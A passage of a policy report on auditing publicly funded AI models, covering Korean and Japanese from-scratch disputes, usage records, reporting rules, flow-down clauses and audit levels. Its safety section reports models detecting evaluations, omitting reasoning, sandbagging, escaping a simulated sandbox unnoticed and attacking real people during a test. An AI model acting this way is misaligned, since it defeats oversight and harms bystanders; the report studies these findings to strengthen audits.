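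Naver argued that the encoders were a minor part of its system and that it had encoders of its own. Kan and colleagues write that Naver also said it could replace the Qwen parts at any time. They add that the government was at first unclear about what teams could borrow, and decided only after the teams had submitted their models that even auxiliary parts needed new weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Vice Minister Ryu disagreed, saying that the guidelines contained relevant examples, the ministry had explained the rule at information sessions, and Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand. Naver's written explanation arrived after the evaluation had started, so the ministry did not consider it.

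At the same briefing, however, Ryu promised more detailed guidelines on what "from scratch" means, possibly with different scores for different degrees of reuse. This suggests the original rule was not entirely clear. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. An award that requires training from scratch could avoid such a dispute by listing the parts of the model the rule covers, including encoders and vocabularies.

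Comparing GPU-hours would probably not have exposed the encoders, since training a small auxiliary network takes few GPU-hours compared with training the main model. An auditor would have had to notice that the logs contained no encoder training, or ask where each part came from.

### Later rounds in South Korea

The ministry then held an extra competition for a fourth place, which Motif Technologies won. For the second round, it again used ten outside experts, who also checked each model against a minimum standard of originality, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026, in Korean). After calls for stronger checks of independence and practical usefulness, the ministry raised the points for the related criteria from 10 to 15.

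A minimum standard for originality is more useful than points. In the second round, only 2.4 of the 35 points for expert judgment separated the first team from the last (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*, in Korean). If originality only earned points, a team could make up for copied weights with better plans or a more popular product. The ministry treated new weights as a condition for staying in, so it eliminated Naver despite its high score.

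The second round also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check an expert committee. The ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026 despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). Kan and colleagues call the criteria for expert judgment opaque. They also heard that the experts worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, which is unrelated to how the company trained its model. The ministry published the best and average scores in each category, but not every team's scores, and said it had to consider the effect on the companies. It could protect them and still publish whether each model met the originality standard and which evidence the experts used.

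### Japan and Rakuten AI 3.0

In July 2025, METI and NEDO, the public research agency that runs GENIAC with METI, selected the online retailer Rakuten for the third round of support. Rakuten (2025) announced that it would develop an open-weight foundation model with new techniques to expand the model's memory. In December, Rakuten (2025) presented Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters, and made it available in Rakuten's own services. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best models from the open source community" without naming any. It also quoted Watanabe Takuya, director of METI's AI industry strategy office, who welcomed the model and hoped it would "lead Japan's AI industry".

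On March 17, 2026, Rakuten (2026) published the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 and stated that GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. Within a day, developers noticed that the configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", the name of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (King of Computer Media blog, 2026) reports that the number and size of the layers also matched those of DeepSeek's model. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a Hugging Face page for a compressed version, also lists 671 billion parameters and the DeepSeek-V3 architecture.

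DeepSeek's license allows anyone to change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. According to King of Computer Media, which is openly hostile to Rakuten, Rakuten left out DeepSeek's license and published its model under a different one. After the criticism, Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Critics pointed out that Rakuten had openly named the French model Mistral-7B as the basis of an earlier model.

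The configuration file alone shows only a shared design. The copyright file and Rakuten's own reference to open-source models make it very likely that the company also started from DeepSeek's weights. Both sets of weights are public, so a direct comparison could settle the question. The training logs could also settle it. Rakuten reports 40 billion active parameters. At 40% utilization, pretraining a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 million H100-hours, while training an existing one on another 100 billion tokens would take about 17,000. These token counts are hypothetical, but a total anywhere near the lower figure would rule out training from scratch.

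It is less clear whether Rakuten broke any condition of its award. METI's *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* (in Japanese), a preview of the 2025 call, cites the need to build Japan's own AI research and development capacity. A company can build some of that capacity by adapting a foreign model. Rakuten's announcements mention no rule like the Korean one. If there was none, the company may have used the subsidy properly and failed only to credit DeepSeek clearly. METI and NEDO do not appear to have commented publicly since the discovery.

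### What outsiders found and what closed weights would have hidden

Outsiders found the DeepSeek connection in a public file, and nothing suggests that METI or NEDO had used a right of access to look for it. The Upstage dispute also began with public files, although the accusation was wrong. Naver had named the outside encoders in its own technical report, and their use became controversial after the teams presented their models in December, before the committee began its work. The state then confirmed the facts and decided that they broke the rule.

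Closed weights would have made the biggest difference in Japan. For three months, Rakuten AI 3.0 ran on the company's own systems, where the public couldn't open its files. The one clue was in Rakuten's December announcement, which described a model with three dense layers and eight experts per token, plus a shared one. A DeepSeek configuration file on Hugging Face lists the same numbers. But the connection to DeepSeek became widely known only when Rakuten published the weights. If Rakuten had kept them closed, probably only an auditor with access to the files could have established the link.

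If Upstage's weights had been closed, Ko could not have compared them with GLM's, and Upstage would have been spared a false accusation. But independent researchers could not have examined the claim either, and the public would have had to rely on what Upstage chose to show. The public would still have learned about Naver's encoders, because Naver disclosed them. A less honest team could have left them out of its report, and the experts would then have needed the model's files or complete logs to find them.

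Auditors still need a right of access when a developer publishes its weights, because the weights show what the developer released, not how it used its public computing time. Studying the published model would not reveal an undeclared second one. If a developer wants to keep its weights closed, the auditor can bring public models to the developer's premises and compare them with the closed model there, so the weights never have to leave the building.

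## Following the model into products and partners' hands

Training logs end when training does, so an auditor needs other evidence to learn what happened to the model afterwards. How much evidence exists depends mainly on who is running the model, which could be anyone from the developer's staff to strangers who download the weights. The award's definition of a pertinent record determines whether it covers a particular use, but even a broad definition doesn't help if nobody kept the records.

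Suppose again that a developer has trained a model with 2.21 million publicly funded GPU-hours and now sells it as a chat product and licenses a version to a bank.

### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, for example to write code or generate training data for the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes internal use in the audits it proposes for frontier developers, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A funding agency will also want to know whether the developer mainly uses the model for something other than what it promised.

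The basic evidence is a deployment register, which lists every place the model runs, with the version, purpose, start date and person responsible. The award should require the company to keep one, since it might not otherwise do so. The auditor can compare the register with the company's access controls, which record who can use the model, and the logs of the chips that run it.

A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 60 billion operations to process each token. Chips that answer requests often reach a smaller share of their peak speed than chips used for training. At 10% of peak, 250 H100s running all month could process about 1 trillion tokens. If the register lists only a coding assistant that handled 50 billion tokens that month, the auditor should ask what else the chips were doing. They may have been idle, or the developer may have left something off the register. Checking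 the entries on a list is much easier than confirming that nothing is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

The evidence usually ends when the model's output leaves the system that produced it. A log may record that an engineer generated a million practice questions, but not that the company later trained another model on them. To establish that, the auditor would have to find the questions in the other model's data manifest, which the award may not cover.

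### The developer's own products

The developer can report how many people use its chat product, how many requests they send and from which countries. The auditor can check these figures against the billing system and server logs. The auditor can also hash the model file on the servers and compare the result with the hash of the version the developer declared.

User numbers can mislead if a product combines several models. A chat service might send easy questions to a small model and only a tenth of its requests to the funded one, so the developer should count requests separately for each model version. These counts don't show what people use the model for. The conversations would, but they are private, and the developer may delete them after a few weeks.

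Incident reports cover only the problems that someone noticed, so a developer with few reports may have a safe product or may be bad at finding problems. An auditor can test how well the developer detects them by picking 50 user complaints about harmful answers and checking how many the developer investigated.

### Business customers

A business customer can send requests to the developer's servers or run its own copy of the model. If it uses the developer's servers, the developer has the requests, the answers and the bills, at least until it deletes them. If the customer runs its own copy, the developer may have only a contract and a yearly payment.

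Even complete request logs leave out what the customer did with the answers. If a bank uses the model to summarize loan applications, the logs may contain the summaries, but only the bank knows whether its staff checked them and which applicants it rejected. The developer can give the auditor its customer list, the contract's limits on use, and records of accounts it has warned or closed. To see how the bank made its decisions, the auditor would need the bank's consent or an audit term in its license for the model. It may be easier to ask the bank's regulator, which probably already has the power to examine those decisions.

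### Partners who modify the model

A partner that receives the weights can train them further, build them into its own software and pass the result on. The developer should have the hash of the version it delivered and the license, which specifies what the partner may change and whether it may sublicense the model. The partner has the rest of the evidence, including its training data, test results and customer list.

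The license can require the partner to report each new version and product to the developer. But if the partner sublicenses the model to 20 software firms, the developer may not know their names, let alone their customers. The auditor can ask for a list of sublicensees, but tracing the model any further depends on other companies' records and goodwill.

### Strangers who download the weights

If the developer publishes the weights, it can usually show the auditor little more than download counts and the modified versions people have published on sites such as Hugging Face. Neither measures use, since an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and one copy can serve a million people. The license may forbid some uses, but people who violate it are unlikely to tell the developer.

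Researchers or police sometimes trace a harmful use back to a particular model, so the developer should keep any reports it receives from them. When no such link has been found, the auditor can learn more from the decision to publish the model, by asking which uses the developer foresaw, what it tested beforehand and how it responded to warnings.

### Reports on federally funded inventions

The United States already makes funding recipients report on how they use some publicly funded technology. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, businesses and other recipients can own the inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must disclose the inventions, apply for patents and try to bring them to market. The government gets a free license to use each invention, and can take ownership if the recipient misses the law's deadlines.

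The act also lets agencies require regular reports on use. Since October 2023, recipients have had to file a report every year for each invention they keep and report through iEdison, the government's online system, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026).

The Energy Department has its own reporting rule for companies, *Reporting on utilization of subject inventions* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that owns an invention made under an award must normally report on it every year for at least ten years after first disclosing it. The duty continues after the award ends, and a company that fails to report could lose its rights to the invention, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Invention Utilization Reports*. An agency could adapt the rule's five reporting items to an AI model.

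| Energy Department item | Possible equivalent for a funded model |
|---|---|
| Status of development | Versions in testing, in use and withdrawn |
| Date of first commercial sale or use | Dates of first internal use and first release |
| Gross royalties | Income from licenses and paid access |
| Place of manufacture | Countries and data centers where the model runs |
| Other data the department reasonably specifies | Requests by sector, licensees and serious incidents |

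The ten-year period suits AI better than the three years of access common in US contracts. But a yearly report is too slow for a model that the developer may replace after eight months. Federally funded inventions usually take much longer to reach the market. Energy Department officials told GAO that about 11% of the data in iEdison concerned licensed inventions and about 2% concerned commercialized ones. The developer of a funded model could report every quarter and whenever it releases a new version.

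The act also covers only inventions, not everything a project produces. Some recipients told GAO that they decline to own a software invention because they prefer to protect the software through copyright or trade secrets. A developer could patent a new training method but keep the model's weights secret. Its reports would cover the method and might never mention the chat product, so an AI award should require reports on the model itself.

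Nobody knows how many inventions go unreported. Recipients cannot use iEdison to report that an award produced no inventions, so an agency that receives no report cannot tell whether one was due. The Energy Department asks recipients to certify at the end of an award that they have reported every invention, and searches patent records for any they left out. The standards agency that runs iEdison told GAO that adding reports of "no inventions" would require a major redesign and increase costs, since most awards produce none. A ministry with only a dozen AI awards could ask each developer to state every quarter that its register is complete, and would find it easier to act on a false statement than on a missing one.

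An older audit found that the government's own records were poor. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1999) examined 2,083 patents issued in 1997 that should have appeared in two official records of the government's rights. Only 128, or 6.1%, appeared in both. GAO asked the funding agencies about 1,746 of the mismatches, and the agencies could not resolve 70% of them. Many of the errors were clerical. GAO followed up 348 cases with the recipients, who proved they had filed the missing license in 93 cases and said they had filed it with an earlier, related application in another 161. But GAO also found 11 inventions that nobody had reported.

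These figures are old and concern licenses rather than use. Still, the auditors could start from a public list of patents. No such list exists for AI models that companies use internally or license privately, so gaps in an AI developer's reports would be harder for an agency to detect.

Reporting also costs money. One university told GAO it hired a full-time employee after the 2023 change to iEdison. Another said the information was particularly hard to collect when licenses involved sublicensees. An AI developer whose partners pass the model on would have the same problem.

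### How flow-down clauses work

An audit right in an award does not bind the recipient's partners unless a flow-down clause extends it to them. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a subcontract that has to include the standard audit clause must repeat all of it, including the duty to pass it on, so the right can reach a subcontractor's own subcontractors. The parties may change the clause only to identify themselves and the government's contracting officer, so the officer can ask a subcontractor for records without going through the main contractor.

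A similar rule applies to grants. In a notice to its grant recipients, NIH (2023), the US medical research agency, quotes the requirement that partners open their records to the main recipient and auditors.

Both rules are meant for partners that help carry out the funded work. The bank only licenses the finished model, so neither rule would normally apply to it. The award would have to require the developer to include audit terms in its licenses, and those terms should let the agency enforce them directly. Otherwise the agency would depend on the developer to enforce them, and the developer may not want to upset a paying customer.

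A clause can fail because someone forgot to include it, the partner never kept the records, or the partner passed the model to a company that had signed nothing. It can also fail when the wording is adequate but the partner refuses to cooperate, as happened with a US health grant.

### The EcoHealth grant

In 2014, NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk of new coronaviruses from bats. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General, later examined the arrangement. EcoHealth's agreement with the institute allowed it to examine and audit the institute's records of the funded work. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute, because the grant rules leave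 the main recipient to monitor its partners.

The institute cooperated for years. EcoHealth's staff met the institute's scientists at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and traveled to Wuhan at least once a year, but they apparently did not collect copies of the laboratory notebooks during that time.

In April 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak, NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. On November 5, 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the original notebook entries and electronic files behind two progress reports covering work from June 2017 to May 2019. EcoHealth passed the request on to the institute, and HHS (2025) lists an email from EcoHealth to the institute ten days later. The institute did not provide the records. EcoHealth told the inspector general that it was unlikely to receive them, and a senior NIH official acknowledged that they might never arrive.

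The HHS Office of Inspector General attributed this partly to the institute's lack of cooperation and partly to rules that rely on the main recipient to monitor its partners. It added that political issues in some countries can prevent a partner from cooperating. The timing probably made things worse, because NIH asked for the notebooks more than two years after the work they described and about 18 months after it had stopped the payments, when it could no longer withhold money from the institute under that grant.

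In August 2022, NIH told EcoHealth that it was ending the institute's part of the grant. In July 2023, the health department cut the institute off from US funding and recommended a formal ban (Anchorage Daily News, *U.S. cuts funding to Wuhan lab embroiled in pandemic probes*, 2023). In January 2025, the department also barred EcoHealth and its former president for five years (House Oversight Committee, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals*, 2025). These penalties may deter other recipients, but they do not get an auditor the missing notebooks.

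NIH first planned to make foreign partners send copies of all notebooks and data to the main recipient, according to UMBC's *NIH Final Updated Policy Guidance for Subaward/Consortium*. After public comments, NIH (2023) required only that partners provide access to copies at least once a year, and allowed that access to be entirely electronic. In May 2025, NIH (2025) stopped issuing awards that pass money to foreign partners through a main recipient, because some recipients had not reported these payments accurately. Foreign partners now receive separate awards, which create "direct, legal relationships" with the agency, according to NIH's *Submitting Applications with International Collaborations* (2026).

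A direct relationship does not guarantee good oversight, because the funding agency still has to notice when a report is missing and ask for it. The Washington Times (2023) quotes an inspector general's finding that NIH had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports on foreign grant recipients.

An AI funder could apply the same lesson by collecting a partner's records while the partner still wants something from the developer. The developer could withhold each new version of the model until the partner has delivered its change log, test results and list of products for the previous one. Any partner that receives the weights could also sign a short agreement directly with the funder. If a foreign government might block an inspection, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and give the partner only remote access.

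### Users' privacy and customers' secrets

Customer contracts and a count of requests by sector can show a funder whether a model is serving the purpose that public money paid for. If a developer promised a tool for hospitals but earns most of its income from advertisers, these records would reveal it. The requests themselves would too, and a funder can argue that it needs to see them, but an auditor can find out that hospitals send only 8% of the requests without reading patients' questions.

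Reading users' conversations could also do harm. People tell chat products about their illnesses, debts and problems at work, and they have no agreement with the funding agency. The Energy Department promises to keep companies' confidential reports within the government as far as the law permits. That protects a company from its competitors, but it would not reassure a user worried about the government itself.

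Business customers have secrets too. The bank's requests may contain loan files, and its standing instructions to the model may reveal how it assesses borrowers. If customers thought a ministry could read this, many would choose a competitor that had taken no public money.

The claim is therefore too broad. A funder usually needs to know the developer's main customer groups and whether the developer enforces its rules. It needs the content of particular conversations only when other evidence cannot settle a serious question.

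### Checking use without reading everything

Aggregate reports are the least intrusive option. The developer counts requests by sector, country and model version, and leaves out any group small enough to identify a customer. It must also take care with overlapping groups, because if one report covers all 12 hospitals that use the model and another covers 11 of them, anyone can subtract to get the twelfth hospital's figures. The auditor can check how the developer produced the totals without taking any customer's data away.

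To answer questions about the content of conversations, a third party could read a random sample and report only the results. It could work in a clean room, an isolated environment that sensitive data cannot easily leave. Removing names beforehand would help, but a message about a rare illness in a small town can still identify its author. The agency should choose and pay the third party, so that the developer cannot pick a lenient one.

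Sampling conversations is a good way to find common uses of a model, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a product handles 10 million conversations a month and an auditor finds no forbidden use in a random sample of 3,000, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. That could still mean almost 10,000 cases a month. If there were only ten cases, the sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

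Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share. An AI system could sort all 10 million conversations, but even a low error rate would produce many false flags. If 10,000 conversations break the rules, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 109,000, of which only 9,000 are real cases. Reporting the raw count would overstate the number of violations more than tenfold, so a person would still have to check a sample of the flagged conversations.

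Auditors should get the most intrusive access only after an incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after serious incidents and major releases, alongside regular audits. An award could let the auditor see specific conversations if there is good evidence that the model contributed to a death, a major cyberattack or a large leak of personal data. The access should cover only the relevant accounts and dates, and the auditor should be allowed to use the material only for that investigation.

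A developer may be reluctant to declare an incident, so a regulator's finding or a credible outside complaint should also count as a declaration. The award should then require the developer to stop deleting the relevant logs immediately. If the developer normally deletes conversations after 30 days and a complaint arrives 40 days after the conversation, the auditor will have to rely on the customer's copy, if there is one. Some evidence will be lost this way, but storing everyone's conversations for years in case of an incident would put far more people's privacy at risk.

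## Examining the model's safety and the developer's practices

Suppose the hypothetical developer's award also requires it to test whether each version of the funded model can help someone carry out a cyberattack before releasing it, and to hold back any version that fails. An auditor could use GPU logs to confirm that the company ran a test, but would have to examine the model itself and how the company makes decisions to find out whether the test was any good and whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

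### Standards to audit against

An auditor may measure that the model wrote working attack code in 3% of attempts, but that result becomes an audit finding only if some standard specifies the highest acceptable rate.

The award's terms are the most useful standard for an audit, because the funding agency can act on a breach by withholding support or ending the agreement. But the terms have to be precise. If the developer promises to "test for dangerous abilities", an auditor can conclude only that some test took place. If the award specifies the test tasks, the model version, the pass mark, the deadline and whether the safeguards must be off, the auditor can determine whether the developer ran the required test and whether the model passed.

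Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. An auditor can judge whether a company followed its framework, but this doesn't establish that the rules are strict enough, and the company can rewrite them. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of several large developers with the four kinds of risk they think audits should cover. The policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. An award could refer to the framework in force on the day of signing, so that a later, weaker version would not lower the standard.

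A law gives the auditor a standard that the developer cannot rewrite. However, an auditor who works for a funding agency can usually only report evidence of a violation, and the authority that enforces the law decides how to respond. The law may also not apply to the model being audited. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The invented developer's model and Upstage's first tournament model each took about one seventieth of that.

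Technical standards work well in cybersecurity, where an assessor can go through a list of required controls and count the missing ones. Nothing as detailed exists for the safety of AI models. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. A first standard for evaluators, AEF-1, covers matters such as conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. Compliance is a reason to trust a model's evaluators, but it does not make the model safe.

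For now, a funding agency has to write most of the safety standard into the award. It can borrow from the developer's framework and the law, but it should choose the tests and pass marks before the developer knows the results.

### Kinds of access

An auditor who can only send queries to the finished product sees roughly what a customer sees. The auditor can test whether the product refuses obvious requests for attack code and whether rewording a request gets around the refusal. If the product refuses everything, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability, whether it has learned to refuse, or whether a separate filter blocked the answer.

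Querying the model without its safeguards helps to separate these explanations. The developer can switch off the filters or provide a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. If the model completes 2 of 100 attack tasks with its safeguards on and 60 with them off, it can help an attacker, and the product's safety depends on the safeguards. The auditor should then ask whether the bank that licensed its own copy also received the filters, and who can turn them off.

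Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors with access to this text, often called the chain of thought, can use it to see whether a model failed a task by mistake or on purpose. The text can also show that the model noticed it was being tested. But a model can leave out part of its reasoning, so finding nothing suspicious proves little.

An auditor with the weights can briefly train the model further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. Specialists can also search the model's internals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". Auditors can use the internals to investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. They can also compute a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with that of the model customers use. This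 last check matters even for a modest audit, because testing the wrong version doesn't show how the product behaves.

An auditor can use the training records to check whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a good score may reflect memorization. The auditor can also rerun a sample of the developer's tests and compare the scores with the recorded ones.

Staff interviews show how people apply the written rules. The policy may require two weeks for safety testing, while the engineer who ran the tests remembers getting four days. The auditor should speak to staff from several teams, without their managers present, and should ask for documents that support or contradict what they say.

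Decision records show what the company did with the results. They include release checklists, minutes, warnings that staff sent to senior managers, and any exceptions to the rules. If the model failed the cyberattack test on a Monday and the company released it on Thursday, the auditor needs to know who saw the result, what changed in between and who approved the release, which cannot be learned from access to the model.

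The most useful kind of access depends partly on the auditor's expertise. A ministry with few AI specialists might learn more from ten interviews and the release file than from a copy of the weights it can't analyze. But documents and interviews depend more on the developer's honesty than the auditor's own tests do, so the best evidence combines them with testing. For the hypothetical award, the auditor would need the model with its safeguards off and the records of every test run and of the decision to release.

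### Why behavior tests are not enough

A test of behavior is most informative if the model would act the same way outside the test, which has become less safe to assume. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) (in Chinese). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

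A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently. But if it behaves better, the results could be badly misleading. For example, a model might break a rule in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and in 0.1% of tasks it takes to be tests. If it suspected a test in 96% of an auditor's runs, it would break the rule in about 0.3% of all the runs. In ordinary use, where it suspected nothing, the rate would be about 17 times as high.

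Anthropic used Mythos 5.2's internals to measure test awareness. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, the internals indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. The objection is fair, since an auditor needs to know how much the awareness changes behavior more than how often it occurs. A specialist with access to the internals could suppress the pattern associated with tests, run the same tasks again and compare the results.

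Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker remedy than it used to be. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

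In another experiment, the institute instructed models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused the task in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it was following instructions, so the figure measures ability, and an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the released product would try to escape.

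The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the decline was faster than the institute had expected. A multi-year award should therefore let the auditor change methods, because a clause that grants access only to "the model's reasoning text" could lose most of its value before the award ends.

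A model's awareness that it is being tested makes its good behavior less convincing but doesn't excuse bad behavior. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of a problem even if the model believed it was in a simulation. An auditor should therefore be slow to accept a developer's explanation that a model failed a test because it knew it was being tested.

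### The four AI Assurance Levels

The confidence an audit can give depends on how much the auditor could see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but should be able to rule out serious deception at the highest. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

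| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access added | What the audit could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
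| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals; samples of training logs and data; records of chip use, decisions and incidents; interviews across teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, weights and training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or relevant employee | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
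| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that show any tampering; checks of the chips themselves; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

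They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now because some of the necessary tools are not ready. To rule out a large undisclosed training run, an auditor has to account for all of a company's chips, which is hard even if the company cooperates. Level 3 relies on cryptographic records that tie a finished model to the computation that produced it, and on software that automatically detects changes in a model's behavior. Level 4 has to work even if the company is actively cheating. It would require chips that can prove what they have run, logging software that is mathematically proven correct, and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. They compare level 4 to arms control and expect governments to take part. Organizations would also have to change, since even level 3 assumes that auditors have multiyear access to every relevant decision, are overseen by a separate body, and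 are paid by someone other than the company.

The paper's 2027 dates depended on large investments beginning soon after it appeared. The UK institute's results make those dates look more doubtful, because level 3 relies partly on automated monitoring of a model's behavior.

A level 1 audit would cost 1% to 2% of the roughly $30 million in computing support that each Korean team receives in a round, and a level 2 audit at least 3%. This seems affordable. For the invented award, level 1 would be enough to measure whether the model can help with cyberattacks, but not to verify the rest of the promise, because the auditor would have to take the company's word for how it ran the tests and what it would have done if the model had failed them. In one of the paper's examples of a level 2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release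 rules. An agency could pay for a level 2 audit of the funded model alone.

Brundage and colleagues would object to such a narrow audit. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. The invented developer could pass an audit of its chat product while the bank runs a riskier version, or add a web-browsing tool to the chat product a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately could also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses to plan a whole attack might complete every step if a program splits the attack into harmless-looking tasks. And the company could protect its website well but leave the weights on a poorly secured research server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any filters.

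These are good reasons to include every version of the funded model, the tools connected to it and the storage of its weights in the audit. They don't require the state to audit products it never paid for. But the audit report should name the systems the auditor left out, and should expire when the developer changes the model or its safeguards in a way that could affect the result.

### How the Pentagon assesses contractors' cybersecurity

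The US Defense Department already audits contractors' practices as well as their costs. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements range from who can log in to how a company responds to a break-in. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

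Most scores come from the contractors. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) explains that the Department of Defense (DoD) had relied on companies' own statements and verified them only in some cases. DoD's scoring method (2020) assigns "low" confidence to a self-assessment because the company produced the score. In a medium assessment, government staff review the company's security plan and discuss it with the company. In a high assessment, they also examine the systems and have the company demonstrate the controls. A specialized center at the Defense Contract Management Agency carries out this work.

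The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires contractors to give these assessors access to "facilities, systems, and personnel". This access is closer to what an AI auditor needs than the access under the cost clauses, which focus on records. The contractor can dispute the result within 14 business days, and the department stores the score in a database that contracting officers can consult.

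Self-reported scores can be far too high. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. The company corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena, and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* mentions a smaller settlement, for $507,144 in June 2026, in a case that began with a routine government audit.

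Two settlements don't show how large the typical gap is, but a survey of 302 contractors gives some indication. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), but the share of companies that were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Even a company with an accurate score of 51 fails at least 12 of the 110 requirements. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) notes that CyberSheath paid for the survey. CyberSheath sells compliance services to contractors, so it benefits if they doubt their own work. No outside assessors checked the scores. Still, the loss of confidence suggests that some companies had reported numbers they couldn't support.

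The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program to replace much of this trust with outside checks. Companies at the first level, which handle the least sensitive information, assess themselves. Many at the second level would need a certificate from a private assessor. Government staff assess the companies that handle the most sensitive information. The rollout began in November 2025.

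The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program had too few assessors. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 contractors needed certification at the second level, but the program had authorized only 92 assessment organizations by December 2025. Certificates last three years, so each organization would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. GAO found that the department had no plan for a shortage. The department's inspector general had also found weaknesses in how the program vetted assessors. According to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, for some organizations, nobody had formally confirmed that they had both the certified assessor and the certified quality control lead that the rules require.

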